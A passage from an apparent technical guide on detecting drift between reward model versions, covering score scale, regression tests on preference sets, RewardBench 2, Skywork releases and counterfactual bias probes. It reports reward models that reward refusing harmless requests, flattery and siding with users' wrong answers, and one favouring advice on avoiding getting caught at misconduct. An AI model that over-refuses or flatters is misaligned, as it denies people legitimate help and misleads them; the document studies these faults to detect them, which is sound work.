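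Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because training moves the policy away from that data. They also prove that a low enough expected error on test data guarantees low worst-case regret. But they show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

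A careful comparison would include responses from the old policy, from later stages of training and from deliberate attempts to find something strange, and would report the two versions' agreement on each set separately. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of judges for creative writing, distinguishes agreement on fixed pairs of human stories from agreement on pairs written by a changing policy. It also warns that two judges can give a policy the same overall rating without agreeing on individual responses.

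Even a well-measured distance does not show whether a change was an improvement. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares learned reward models for simulated control before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced their EPIC distance to the true reward in every environment, and agents trained on the fine-tuned models learned faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tracks the best reward function from each round of an automated design process. In that study, distance to a reference reward had almost no rank correlation with performance across tasks (−0.08 on one benchmark and 0.08 on another), though the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The transitions came from a competent policy, so the comparison could have missed differences on other transitions, as the expert sample did with Mirage. Several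 quite different rewards may also be able to teach the same task.

### When a change of scale matters

All these measures ignore scale, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy if the only aim is to maximise the score. Scale matters under the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength, β. The best policy in the kettle example favoured the better answer by 4.5 to 1, and doubling the scores would raise that to 20 to 1.

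With β at 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, a gap of one standard deviation in score makes the higher-scoring answer about 32 times as likely as the other under the first Skywork release, but less than 3 times as likely under the second. A developer who switched to the second release without lowering β would get a much smaller update, even if both releases ranked answers identically. The standard deviations come from one-token answers to one question, so their ratio could be different for ordinary responses.

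Scale can also affect the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives the starting policy's responses nearly equal scores. Two versions can rank responses identically but spread their scores differently, so they can train a policy at different rates. A single version can also give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

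Some training methods remove the scale of rewards before it can affect training. A common one, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where this made a bonus useless. The model answered yes-or-no questions, four samples at a time, and could earn extra reward for agreeing with its answers to other presentations of the same question. Within each group only two rewards were possible, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Correctness put a gap of 1 between them, which the bonus could change by at most 0.25. If one answer in four was right, its normalised reward was 1.73 and the others' was −0.58, whatever the size of the gap. Comparing raw scores would have shown a change that could not affect training.

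Scale also matters when a lab adds signals together, because a signal with a wider spread has more influence on the total. If a new version of one reward model has a third of the old spread, its influence falls to a third even if its official weight stays the same. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends transforming each score before adding it, by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt and taking the logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference. Further improvement on a signal that is already high then counts for less.

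Adding such a step can cause flips by itself. Suppose that, after the subtraction, one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 1.5 for both. The first has the higher plain sum, 4 to 3. After the transformation the totals are −0.71 and −0.40, so the second ranks higher. Each signal still ranks the two responses as before, so a test of the separate reward models would find no change.

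### Splitting a change in a mixture

When the total reward is a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖrₖ, a lab can work out how much of a change came from the weights and how much from the signals. Take one pair of responses and let dₖ be the gap between their scores on signal k. With a prime marking the new version, the change in the total gap is

Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)(dₖ + d′ₖ)/2 + Σ (d′ₖ − dₖ)(wₖ + w′ₖ)/2.

The first sum is the change due to the weights and the second is the change due to the signals. The two always add up to the total change. For a signal new to the mixture, the old weight is zero, and the lab can use the same score gap for both versions.

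An invented example shows how the comparison might work for a mixture of reward signals like GPT-4o's, to which OpenAI added a signal based on user feedback. Each gap is the frank answer's score minus the flattering answer's score.

| Signal | Weight, old → new | Gap, old → new | Change due to weight | Change due to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward model | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.75 | −0.175 | −0.225 |
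| User feedback | 0 → 0.5 | −1.5 → −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |

The frank answer used to lead by 1.0 and now trails by 0.15. The new weights account for −0.925 of the total change of −1.15, or about 80%. But the new weights alone would have left the frank answer ahead by 0.05, and the retrained primary model alone would have left it ahead by 0.75, so both changes were needed to reverse the ranking.

The split depends on how the lab scales each signal. If a new reward model's scores are twice as large and the lab halves its weight, the mixture is unchanged, but the formula shows a large change in the weight and an equal and opposite change in the signal. The lab can avoid this by first putting both versions of a signal on a common scale. It can divide each version's centred scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses, then multiply that version's weight by the same standard deviation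 to keep the total the same.

This method would apply directly to the reward that Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them. A language model scored each response on every item, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. They then changed the weights but reused the same item scores, so every change in the reward came from the weights. They measured most of these adjustments in standard deviations of the original reward. When they put more weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones, models trained on responses selected with the adjusted reward moved in a conservative direction, even on political topics absent from training.

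The formula works only for rewards that are sums. Some rewards instead use the lowest of several scores, apply a cut-off, or send different prompts to different graders. For these, a lab can replace one component at a time and rescore everything after each replacement. The result may depend on the order of the replacements, so it is best to average the results from more than one order.

### Comparing rubrics and graders

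A grader's score depends on both the language model and the text of the rubric. The reward model built by Yu and colleagues computes its score as a function S(P, Q, X) of a written principle P, a prompt Q and a response X. Replacing a principle that favours brevity with one that favours detail can reverse the ranking of two responses even if the model's weights stay the same.

If a lab has changed both the rubric and the grader model, it can separate their effects by scoring the same responses with all four combinations of old and new rubric and grader. The hypothetical figures below show how much higher a short answer scores than a long one.

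| | Old grader model | New grader model |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| New rubric | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The new rubric raises the short answer's lead by 1.5 with the old model and by 2.6 with the new one, an average of 2.05. The new model raises it by 0.4 under the old rubric and by 1.5 under the new one, an average of 0.95. The two averages add up to the whole shift of 3.0, from −1.0 to 2.0. The new rubric has a much larger effect with the new model, which suggests that the new model applies the new wording more strictly. With only the old pairing and the new pairing, the lab would see the same total shift but could not tell how much of it came from the rubric and how much from the model.

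A grader that uses more of the scoring scale will make every lead look bigger. Standardising the scores in each cell, or just counting flips against the old pairing, helps correct for this. Scoring each cell twice shows how often a grader's scores change between runs. The lab also needs to run the new rubric on the old model while it still has access, which it may lose if another company provides the model.

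*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports two comparisons that show why a full test is useful. In the first, a small Llama model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same responses using a one-sentence description of what the user wanted to hear. Tau was 0.438, which means they agreed on about 72% of pairs if there were no ties. The second compared Claude with GPT-4.1 mini on a more concrete measure, and tau was 0.745, or about 87% of pairs. The paper attributes the lower agreement in the first comparison to the one-sentence description, which left a lot open, such as the user's taste in writing style. That is plausible, but the change of model could also explain some or all of the difference, and scores from all the models on both tasks would be needed to tell.

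Gaebler and colleagues compared their rubric-based reward with five neural reward models, which score responses without a rubric. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks instead of scores. On about 800 responses to potentially harmful requests, agreement depended on which language model had applied the rubric and supplied the rankings for fitting its weights. With Gemma 3 12B or Qwen3 14B, the rubric-based reward agreed with the neural models about as closely as they agreed with one another. With GPT-OSS 20B, the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was lower on the other tests, which covered political questions, flattery and gender bias.

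The rubric's wording was the same for all three models, so it can't explain the lower figures for GPT-OSS. The grader, the fitted weights and some of the responses differed between models, and any of these could have lowered the figures. Scoring one set of responses with each grader and each set of weights would separate these causes.

Gaebler and colleagues also warn that closer agreement with existing reward models is not always desirable, since models trained on people's preferences can reward flattery. They found an incentive for sycophancy in their own fitted reward too. When they penalised sycophancy, the trained models' feedback depended much less on users' stated opinions.

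## What does a held-out preference set show about a new version?

Labs usually check a new reward model by running it on a held-out set, a collection of preference pairs that they kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that labellers preferred. If a lab runs every version on the same set, the set becomes a regression test, the software term for a check that an update has not broken something that used to work. Accuracy alone summarizes such a test poorly, because pairs that the update fixes offset pairs that it breaks.

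### Fixed pairs and broken pairs

Suppose the set has 2,000 pairs, and accuracy rises from 90% with the old version to 91% with the new one.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,700 | 100 |
| Old version wrong | 120 | 80 |

The update fixed 120 pairs and broke 100, so accuracy rose by only one percentage point although 11% of the verdicts changed.

McNemar's test shows whether such a gain could easily be luck. It ignores the pairs on which the versions agree. If both versions were equally accurate in general, a flip would be as likely to fix a pair as to break one. With b pairs fixed and c broken, the test statistic is

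χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (120 − 100)² / 220 ≈ 1.8.

The usual threshold for significance is 3.84. Two equally accurate versions would differ by at least as much as these two about 18% of the time, so the gain is not significant. To reach the threshold with 220 flips, the update would have to fix at least 125 pairs and break no more than 95.

The test only detects a change in accuracy. If the update had fixed 110 pairs and broken 110 others, χ² would be zero, even though the two versions would disagree on 220 pairs. To find out whether the reward has changed, a lab needs the number of disagreements as well as the net gain in accuracy.

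*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating classifiers, uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate in the example is 100 in 2,000, or 5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate. Here that is 5% divided by 9%, or 56%, so more than half of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining a classifier on its old data plus new data tends to produce many negative flips even when accuracy improves. Researchers now also use the measure for language model updates and preference training, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes.

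Some flips come from how the lab runs the test. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an open reward model whose accuracy on one dataset rose from 42.9% to 47.6% when the batch size, the number of texts scored at once, changed from one to two. Better handling of long texts and padding reduced these swings, but the article still describes an error of 1–3% as unavoidable on most results. The one-point gain in the example is within that range. A lab should therefore score both versions with identical settings. It can also score the old version twice with different batch sizes to see how many pairs flip when the model stays the same.

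### Sorting the flips

Flips are more informative if the lab has tagged each pair beforehand with its topic and the relevant clause in the lab's rules for model behaviour. These invented figures show the same 220 flips by clause.

| Clause | Pairs | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give correct answers | 900 | 62 | 30 |
| Refuse harmful requests | 300 | 22 | 8 |
| Answer harmless requests that sound risky | 200 | 4 | 30 |
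| Disagree with users who are wrong | 100 | 2 | 12 |
| Follow the style guide | 500 | 30 | 20 |

The new version judges correctness better, but its accuracy on harmless requests has fallen by 13 points. The changes in the two rows about refusals probably have a common cause. The new version has switched to preferring the refusal both in the fixed pairs with harmful requests and in the broken pairs with harmless ones. Of the 64 flips in these rows, 52 went towards refusing. Some of those 52 are scored as improvements and others as errors, depending on the label, so the lab should also record which trait each flip favoured.

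*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a real reward model with this fault. It rewarded policies for refusing harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalised the same refusals.

A result from a small group of pairs may be due to chance. Among the pairs about disagreeing with users, 12 broke and 2 were fixed. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. But with five clauses, the chance that at least one would look this unusual is about 6%. The lab should write more pairs for the clause about disagreeing with users before it draws a conclusion. Sorting the pairs by topic can then help locate the cause. For instance, if most of the broken pairs about harmless requests were medical, the lab could start by checking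 its medical labels.

Tagging is practical even for large datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models tag preference pairs by task, by how objective the choice was and by how controversial it was. The models also wrote a guideline for judging each pair. Human annotators checked and edited the tags on the pairs they labelled.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public test set of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. In most domains, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

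| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should favour | Score of an experimental Skywork V2 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 87.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 67.8 |
| Maths | 183 | A correct solution | 83.1 |
| Safety | 450 | A refusal | 97.3 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question the user asked | 99.2 |
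| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | 83.9 |

The Skywork model's average of 86.5 is the highest that Liu and colleagues report. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), Wang, He and colleagues included a different Skywork V2 model, which scored highest in their table on this benchmark, with 78.2. When Malik and colleagues released the benchmark, leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench* (2024).

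The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. A pass-or-fail score can also miss drift, because two versions may both fail a prompt while favouring different wrong answers. A lab would need to compare the full rankings to catch this.

The Ties domain comes closest to testing for arbitrary preferences. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A model earns marks for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right ones. A new version that began scoring "green" far above the other colours would therefore lose marks.

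A reward model that always preferred refusals would get close to full marks in the Safety domain, because each prompt comes with one refusal and three responses that comply. Malik and colleagues left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do, including subjective matters and requests that treat the model as human. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes some of the questions on which a change in values would be easiest to see.

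Malik and colleagues also found that reward models favour their own base model's writing. They had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Each group tended to rank responses from its own base model, or that model's family, higher than the other groups did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it held when they separated the reward models by training data. A lab that moves to a new base model could therefore see flips that reflect only a preference for that family's style. The lab could check for this by recording which model wrote each response.

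A higher score on a held-out preference set does not guarantee that a reward model will train a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data with the same settings. One started from the same Tulu model as the policy, and the other from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama version scored higher on RewardBench 2, 72.9 to 67.9. But the policy trained with it averaged 54.5 across nine tasks, barely above its starting score of 54.1, while the policy trained with the Tulu version reached 60.4.

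### Three Skywork releases

The Skywork series shows how much we can't learn from benchmark scores when a developer replaces a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) trained the first release, v0.1, on about 82,000 preference pairs selected from seven public datasets. The RewardBench team then warned them that about 5,000 prompts from one of those datasets might overlap with the benchmark. The developers removed the matching pairs from that dataset and retrained with the same settings to produce v0.2.

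After the developers removed the overlap, RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the model built on Llama, and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the one built on Gemma. If the overlap had inflated the first release's score, accuracy should have fallen. The developers suggested that many of the removed pairs had preferences "misaligned with those measured by RewardBench", but left closer study of them to future work. If they are right, removing the pairs to make the test fair also changed what the reward model rewards.

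The later V2 report gives results on seven benchmarks for all three releases. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Benchmark | v0.1 | v0.2 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 62.1 | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.3 | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 69.2 | 66.6 | 86.4 |
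| RM-Bench (substance over style) | 71.8 | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 62.0 | 62.9 | 80.0 |

v0.2 looks like a slight improvement over v0.1 on RewardBench, but it scored 7.1 points lower on RM-Bench, which suggests that style affects its scores more. The missing pairs could be the cause, but so could chance differences between training runs, and one run of each version isn't enough to tell which.

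The Gemma model's average on RewardBench 2 fell by only half a point between v0.1 and v0.2. Factuality rose by 3.0 points and safety by 2.7, while maths fell by 3.3 and instruction following by 2.8. The fall in instruction following amounts to four or five prompts. The percentages do not show how many prompts each update fixed and broke, but anyone can find out by downloading and running both models.

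For V2, the developers collected 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People labelled some pairs, and language models labelled more, using the human-labelled pairs as examples. An automatic filter then kept pairs whose labels agreed with reward models trained on the earlier data. The experimental version in the RewardBench 2 table also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and it scored even higher.

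V2 improved on every benchmark, but the totals show little about which values changed. They don't show whether V2 favours one side of a political argument or how much flattery it tolerates. Guidelines written for each pair helped determine which response counted as better, an approach that Liu and colleagues warn may miss minority preferences. Automated searches have since found biases in V2.

### A reward model before and after training

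*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024; published at the AAAI conference in 2025) looked for changes in particular traits by comparing two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The older model had trained on three datasets about answering questions, summarising and following instructions. The newer one had also trained on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

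GPT-4 Turbo tagged every response in the Anthropic dataset for 19 features. Two were target features, the values that the dataset was meant to teach: helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence, which a reward model might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted each model's scores with the regression

r(t) = αᵢ + Σ β_f · t_f + error,

where t_f records whether response t has feature f, and αᵢ absorbs anything specific to prompt i. The coefficient β_f is the feature imprint, the number of points by which scores differ between responses with and without the feature when the other tagged features are equal.

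| Feature | Imprint before | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaches someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

A lab would want most of these changes from such data, but not the shift against coherence. Average accuracy would not have shown that shift. However, an imprint is only an association, and coherent responses may have differed in some untagged way that lowered their scores under the newer model.

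Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. After training, the reward model newly agreed with the label on 26% of the pairs and newly disagreed on 8%, so about a third of all verdicts flipped. Revel and colleagues use the term "alignment resistance" for the 26% of pairs on which the trained model disagreed with the labels. Some of these disagreements may come from faulty labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but on 47% of those that only the earlier version got right and 34% of those that both got wrong.

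The newer model had trained on these pairs, so they were not held out, and its agreement would probably be lower on fresh ones. The tags are also uncertain. When Revel and colleagues had two other language models tag 1% of the data, agreement was high for harmlessness but poor for eloquence and tone. Both reward models are also DeBERTa models. When Interconnects tested one, five identical texts in one batch got scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. If the study scored texts in batches, some of its flips could be noise.

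### Keeping a test set useful

Contamination, the leak of test material into training data, can make a new version look better than it is. The Skywork overlap may have arisen because the language model that wrote the training prompts had seen the test prompts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists similar overlaps in other popular datasets. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a language model trained partly on six benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher on them than one trained on clean data. Contamination distorts a comparison of versions most when only the new version has seen the pairs, because that version will seem to fix many and break few.

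*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists five remedies for leaked test data: protecting the labels, encrypting the data, adding a marker that helps developers filter the data out of training, searching for leaks afterwards, and replacing old questions with new ones. For V2, the Skywork developers removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, then checked for runs as short as five. Such searches can miss a paraphrase. A lab can better protect its own set by keeping it secret from the team that trains the reward model. This also stops the team from choosing whichever version happens to score best on the set.

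A frozen preference set also becomes outdated. Many of the responses in RewardBench 2 come from models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and a reward model's scores on them may not predict well how it will score a current policy's responses. Tests can also become too easy. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models rose from about 80 to over 90 on the original RewardBench, their scores on other benchmarks did not consistently improve. *RightDiff* (November 2026) still uses the original RewardBench as one of its two main tests.

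A lab can keep a fixed core of pairs for comparisons over many releases and add fresh pairs from the current policy each time. It should score the old version on the fresh pairs too, so that both versions are tested on the same pairs. When its rules change, it should relabel the affected pairs but keep a record of the old labels. Suppose a new rule reverses the labels on 60 of 2,000 pairs. If the new version reverses the old version's preference on 50 of those 60, the intended change has mostly worked. If it also reverses 200 of the other 1,940, those reversals need another explanation.

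People often disagree about the labels. Wang and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, and found that annotators had opposite preferences in 46% of pairs. Disagreement varied by trait, with annotators fully agreeing about harmlessness in 87% of cases. If a test set keeps only one label for a disputed pair, the choice of annotator can decide whether a flip counts as a fix or an error.

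If a lab keeps every vote, it can report flips on agreed and disputed pairs separately. Disputed pairs are worth keeping because a new version that consistently sides with one group of annotators has changed whose preferences it rewards. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for relying on general standards of quality. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) instead wrote prompts that express different preferences, and the best of 24 reward models picked the right response only 49% of the time.

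Better labels cannot help if none of the pairs contain the trait. If one pair in 2,000 contains a goblin metaphor, a random set of 2,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and one or two would barely affect the average. But a lab can look for changes without labels by running both versions on a million pairs of fresh responses. People can then read a sample of the pairs where the two versions prefer different responses, starting with the largest reversals. This will reveal only traits that the policy already shows, so the lab has to write its own responses to test for other traits.

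## Which probes show that a new trait is being rewarded?

A probe tests whether a reward model favours a particular trait, such as flattery. The tester takes a response, writes a second version that changes that trait and as little else as possible, and scores both with the reward model. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair.

### Measuring drift in a named trait

Bias strength is the average score difference over many counterfactual pairs. For a trait A,

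B(A) = mean of [R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)],

where x is the prompt and y is the response. The drift in the trait is the new version's bias strength minus the old version's, with each measured in standard deviations of that version's centred scores.

The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. Suppose flattery adds 0.6 points under the old version, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3.0, and 0.4 points under the new version, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. The bias has fallen by a third in raw points but doubled in standard deviations, from 0.2 to 0.4.

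Published reward models can differ in scale by a factor of nearly four. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 was 10.7 points for one of Skywork's V2 models and 2.8 points for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A one-point bias is therefore about a tenth of the usual gap for the first model and more than a third for the second.

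A tester can also compare existing responses without rewriting them, as OpenAI did in its goblin audit, but the responses may differ in other ways besides the trait.

### Two studies of known biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested four open reward models for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait they made 100 counterfactual pairs and had three people judge each one. They report skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the trait higher, and miscalibration, the share in which the version it scores higher is not the one most of the human judges preferred.

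The reward models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it nearly as often, so miscalibration was lowest for that trait. Averaged over the five traits, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

The reward models preferred the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of those pairs. The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges, including GPT-4o, preferred the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A lab that replaced a reward model with a language-model judge of that generation could have unintentionally increased the reward for flattery.

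Inspecting the training labels may not reveal such biases. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose it only slightly more often than the other (54.4% of the time). But on the counterfactual pairs, the correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. A small imbalance in new preference data might therefore become a much larger one in the reward model.

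Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared reward models before and after a known change. For each trait, they fine-tuned the models on extra pairs in which the worse response had that trait.

| Trait | Change in skew (points) | 95% interval | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 |
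| List formatting | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 |

Two versions whose preference for vague answers differed by 30 points had almost the same average score on the original RewardBench, so a lab that relied on that benchmark could have missed the change.

The intervals are wide because each probe had only 100 pairs, so the fall in sycophancy could be chance. They are also wider than necessary because the method treats the two versions' verdicts as independent, even though both versions judged the same pairs. Suppose the old version prefers the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs and the new one in 45. If the verdicts are treated as independent, the 15-point fall has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the new version switched away from the longer response in 17 pairs and towards it in 2, a paired calculation reduces the margin to about 8 points.

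Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from Skywork's V2 series, one from the Allen Institute, and an older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics, where a solution can grow longer and stay correct. They measured how often each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, first when the correct solution was about 170 words long and then when it was padded to about 480. To test hedging, they began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and measured how much accuracy fell. To test sycophancy, they chose questions that the reward model already judged correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

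| Reward model | Accuracy with short → long correct solution | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |

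DeBERTa rewards length, and the four newer models penalise it. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the old bias. Testing only whether a new version still rewards padding would have made this look like a success, so probes need to test for bias in both directions.

All five models penalised hedging and sometimes favoured answers that agreed with a mistaken user. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy to hedging, but its accuracy was often close to chance, so it had less to lose. All five also favoured some positions in a list of options. DeBERTa preferred the last option, while the others preferred the first to the last. These models are not successive versions from one lab, so the table does not measure drift.

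### When a rewrite changes more than the trait

The main difficulty with counterfactual pairs is that a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues pair a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise with a longer one that also recommends jogging for 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher may be rewarding the extra information or the technical vocabulary rather than the length.

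Adding a fixed phrase, such as the hedge that Fein and colleagues used, avoids most of this problem, but few traits can be expressed that way. For other traits, testers usually ask a language model for a minimal edit, and the rewriting itself can affect the score. To address this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add the trait to a response, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other and not with the original, so GPT-4o had rewritten both texts.

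Suppose rewriting adds 0.5 points to any response, and jargon adds 0.3. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 0.8. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.3, as long as rewriting a second time adds no more points. The prompts need checking too, because in the paper's appendix the prompt for removing list formatting is the same as the one for removing flattery. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, their results for list formatting are unreliable.

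Another remedy is to use several rewriting models. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used three from different developers to probe the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the Skywork V2 series. They measured these bias strengths for three traits, each on prompts about one topic.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
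| Three spaces between words (political opinions) | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| Encouragement to gather evidence (conspiracy theories) | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 |
| Long bullet points (ideas for TikTok videos) | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

If GPT-5 mini had been the only model writing the edits, long bullet points would have looked like the strongest bias in the study. Most of that effect probably came from other changes in GPT-5 mini's rewrites. Results from the three models are very similar for triple spaces, where an edit has little room to change anything else.

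Wang and colleagues also used language models to check the rewrites. For 16 of the 17 traits in their final test, more than 90% of the rewrites contained the intended trait. The exception was long bullet points, at 77%. A model given the original and the rewrite identified essentially the right trait 93% of the time.

These checks can still miss a side effect that all the rewriters share. Many of the original responses came from small models and were curt refusals, such as "I can't help with that." One rewrite added a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing. The reward model scored the longer answer 2.5 to 3.2 points higher on average, but it might have rewarded almost any considerate sentence. A tester could check this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length as a placebo and subtracting its effect.

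Comparing two versions on the same pairs removes side effects that both versions reward equally. If both give 0.2 standard deviations for an extra sentence, that amount cancels out of the drift. If the new version gives 0.5 instead, every probe that adds a sentence will show a drift of 0.3 unrelated to its trait. A similar rise across many unrelated probes therefore suggests a side effect, and a placebo would show the same rise.

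### Searching for traits that nobody named

For traits that nobody thinks to test, Wang and colleagues built an automatic search that proposes its own. It works in five steps:

1. Language models write prompts on 20 topics, such as how-to guides and medical advice. Six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and proposes traits that seem to go with high scores. The researchers did not tell it that they were looking for biases, in case it simply listed well-known ones.
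2. GPT-5 mini adds each proposed trait to a batch of answers.
3. The search measures two things: the reward model's bias strength for the trait, and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgement, prefers the answer with the trait. It looks for traits that the reward model likes and Claude dislikes. It gives priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
4. A language model writes four variations on each surviving trait, and these go through the same tests. The search runs for five rounds.
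5. The finalists face new prompts and all three rewriting models. The researchers then remove duplicates and any trait that people would not mind.

This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict statistical threshold for both the reward model's preference and Claude's dislike. One was a claim to learn continuously from conversations, and another was an unsourced quotation from a named official. When users asked for help with misconduct, the reward model also favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught.

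The most surprising result was that the reward model favored triple spaces. One sampled answer contained a typo, and the search first tested spelling mistakes, which the reward model scored lower. Later versions used doubled words, then extra spaces, then three spaces between every word. On political questions, the reward model scored triple-spaced answers over a point higher on average, while Claude preferred them only 2% of the time.

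The bias depended heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.4 points in answers about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.7 in workplace emails. Across all 20 topics, the average effect was 0.07. A lab that pooled its prompts would have concluded that spacing didn't affect the reward. List formatting shows a similar pattern, with a bias strength of 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A drift report should therefore break each trait down by topic.

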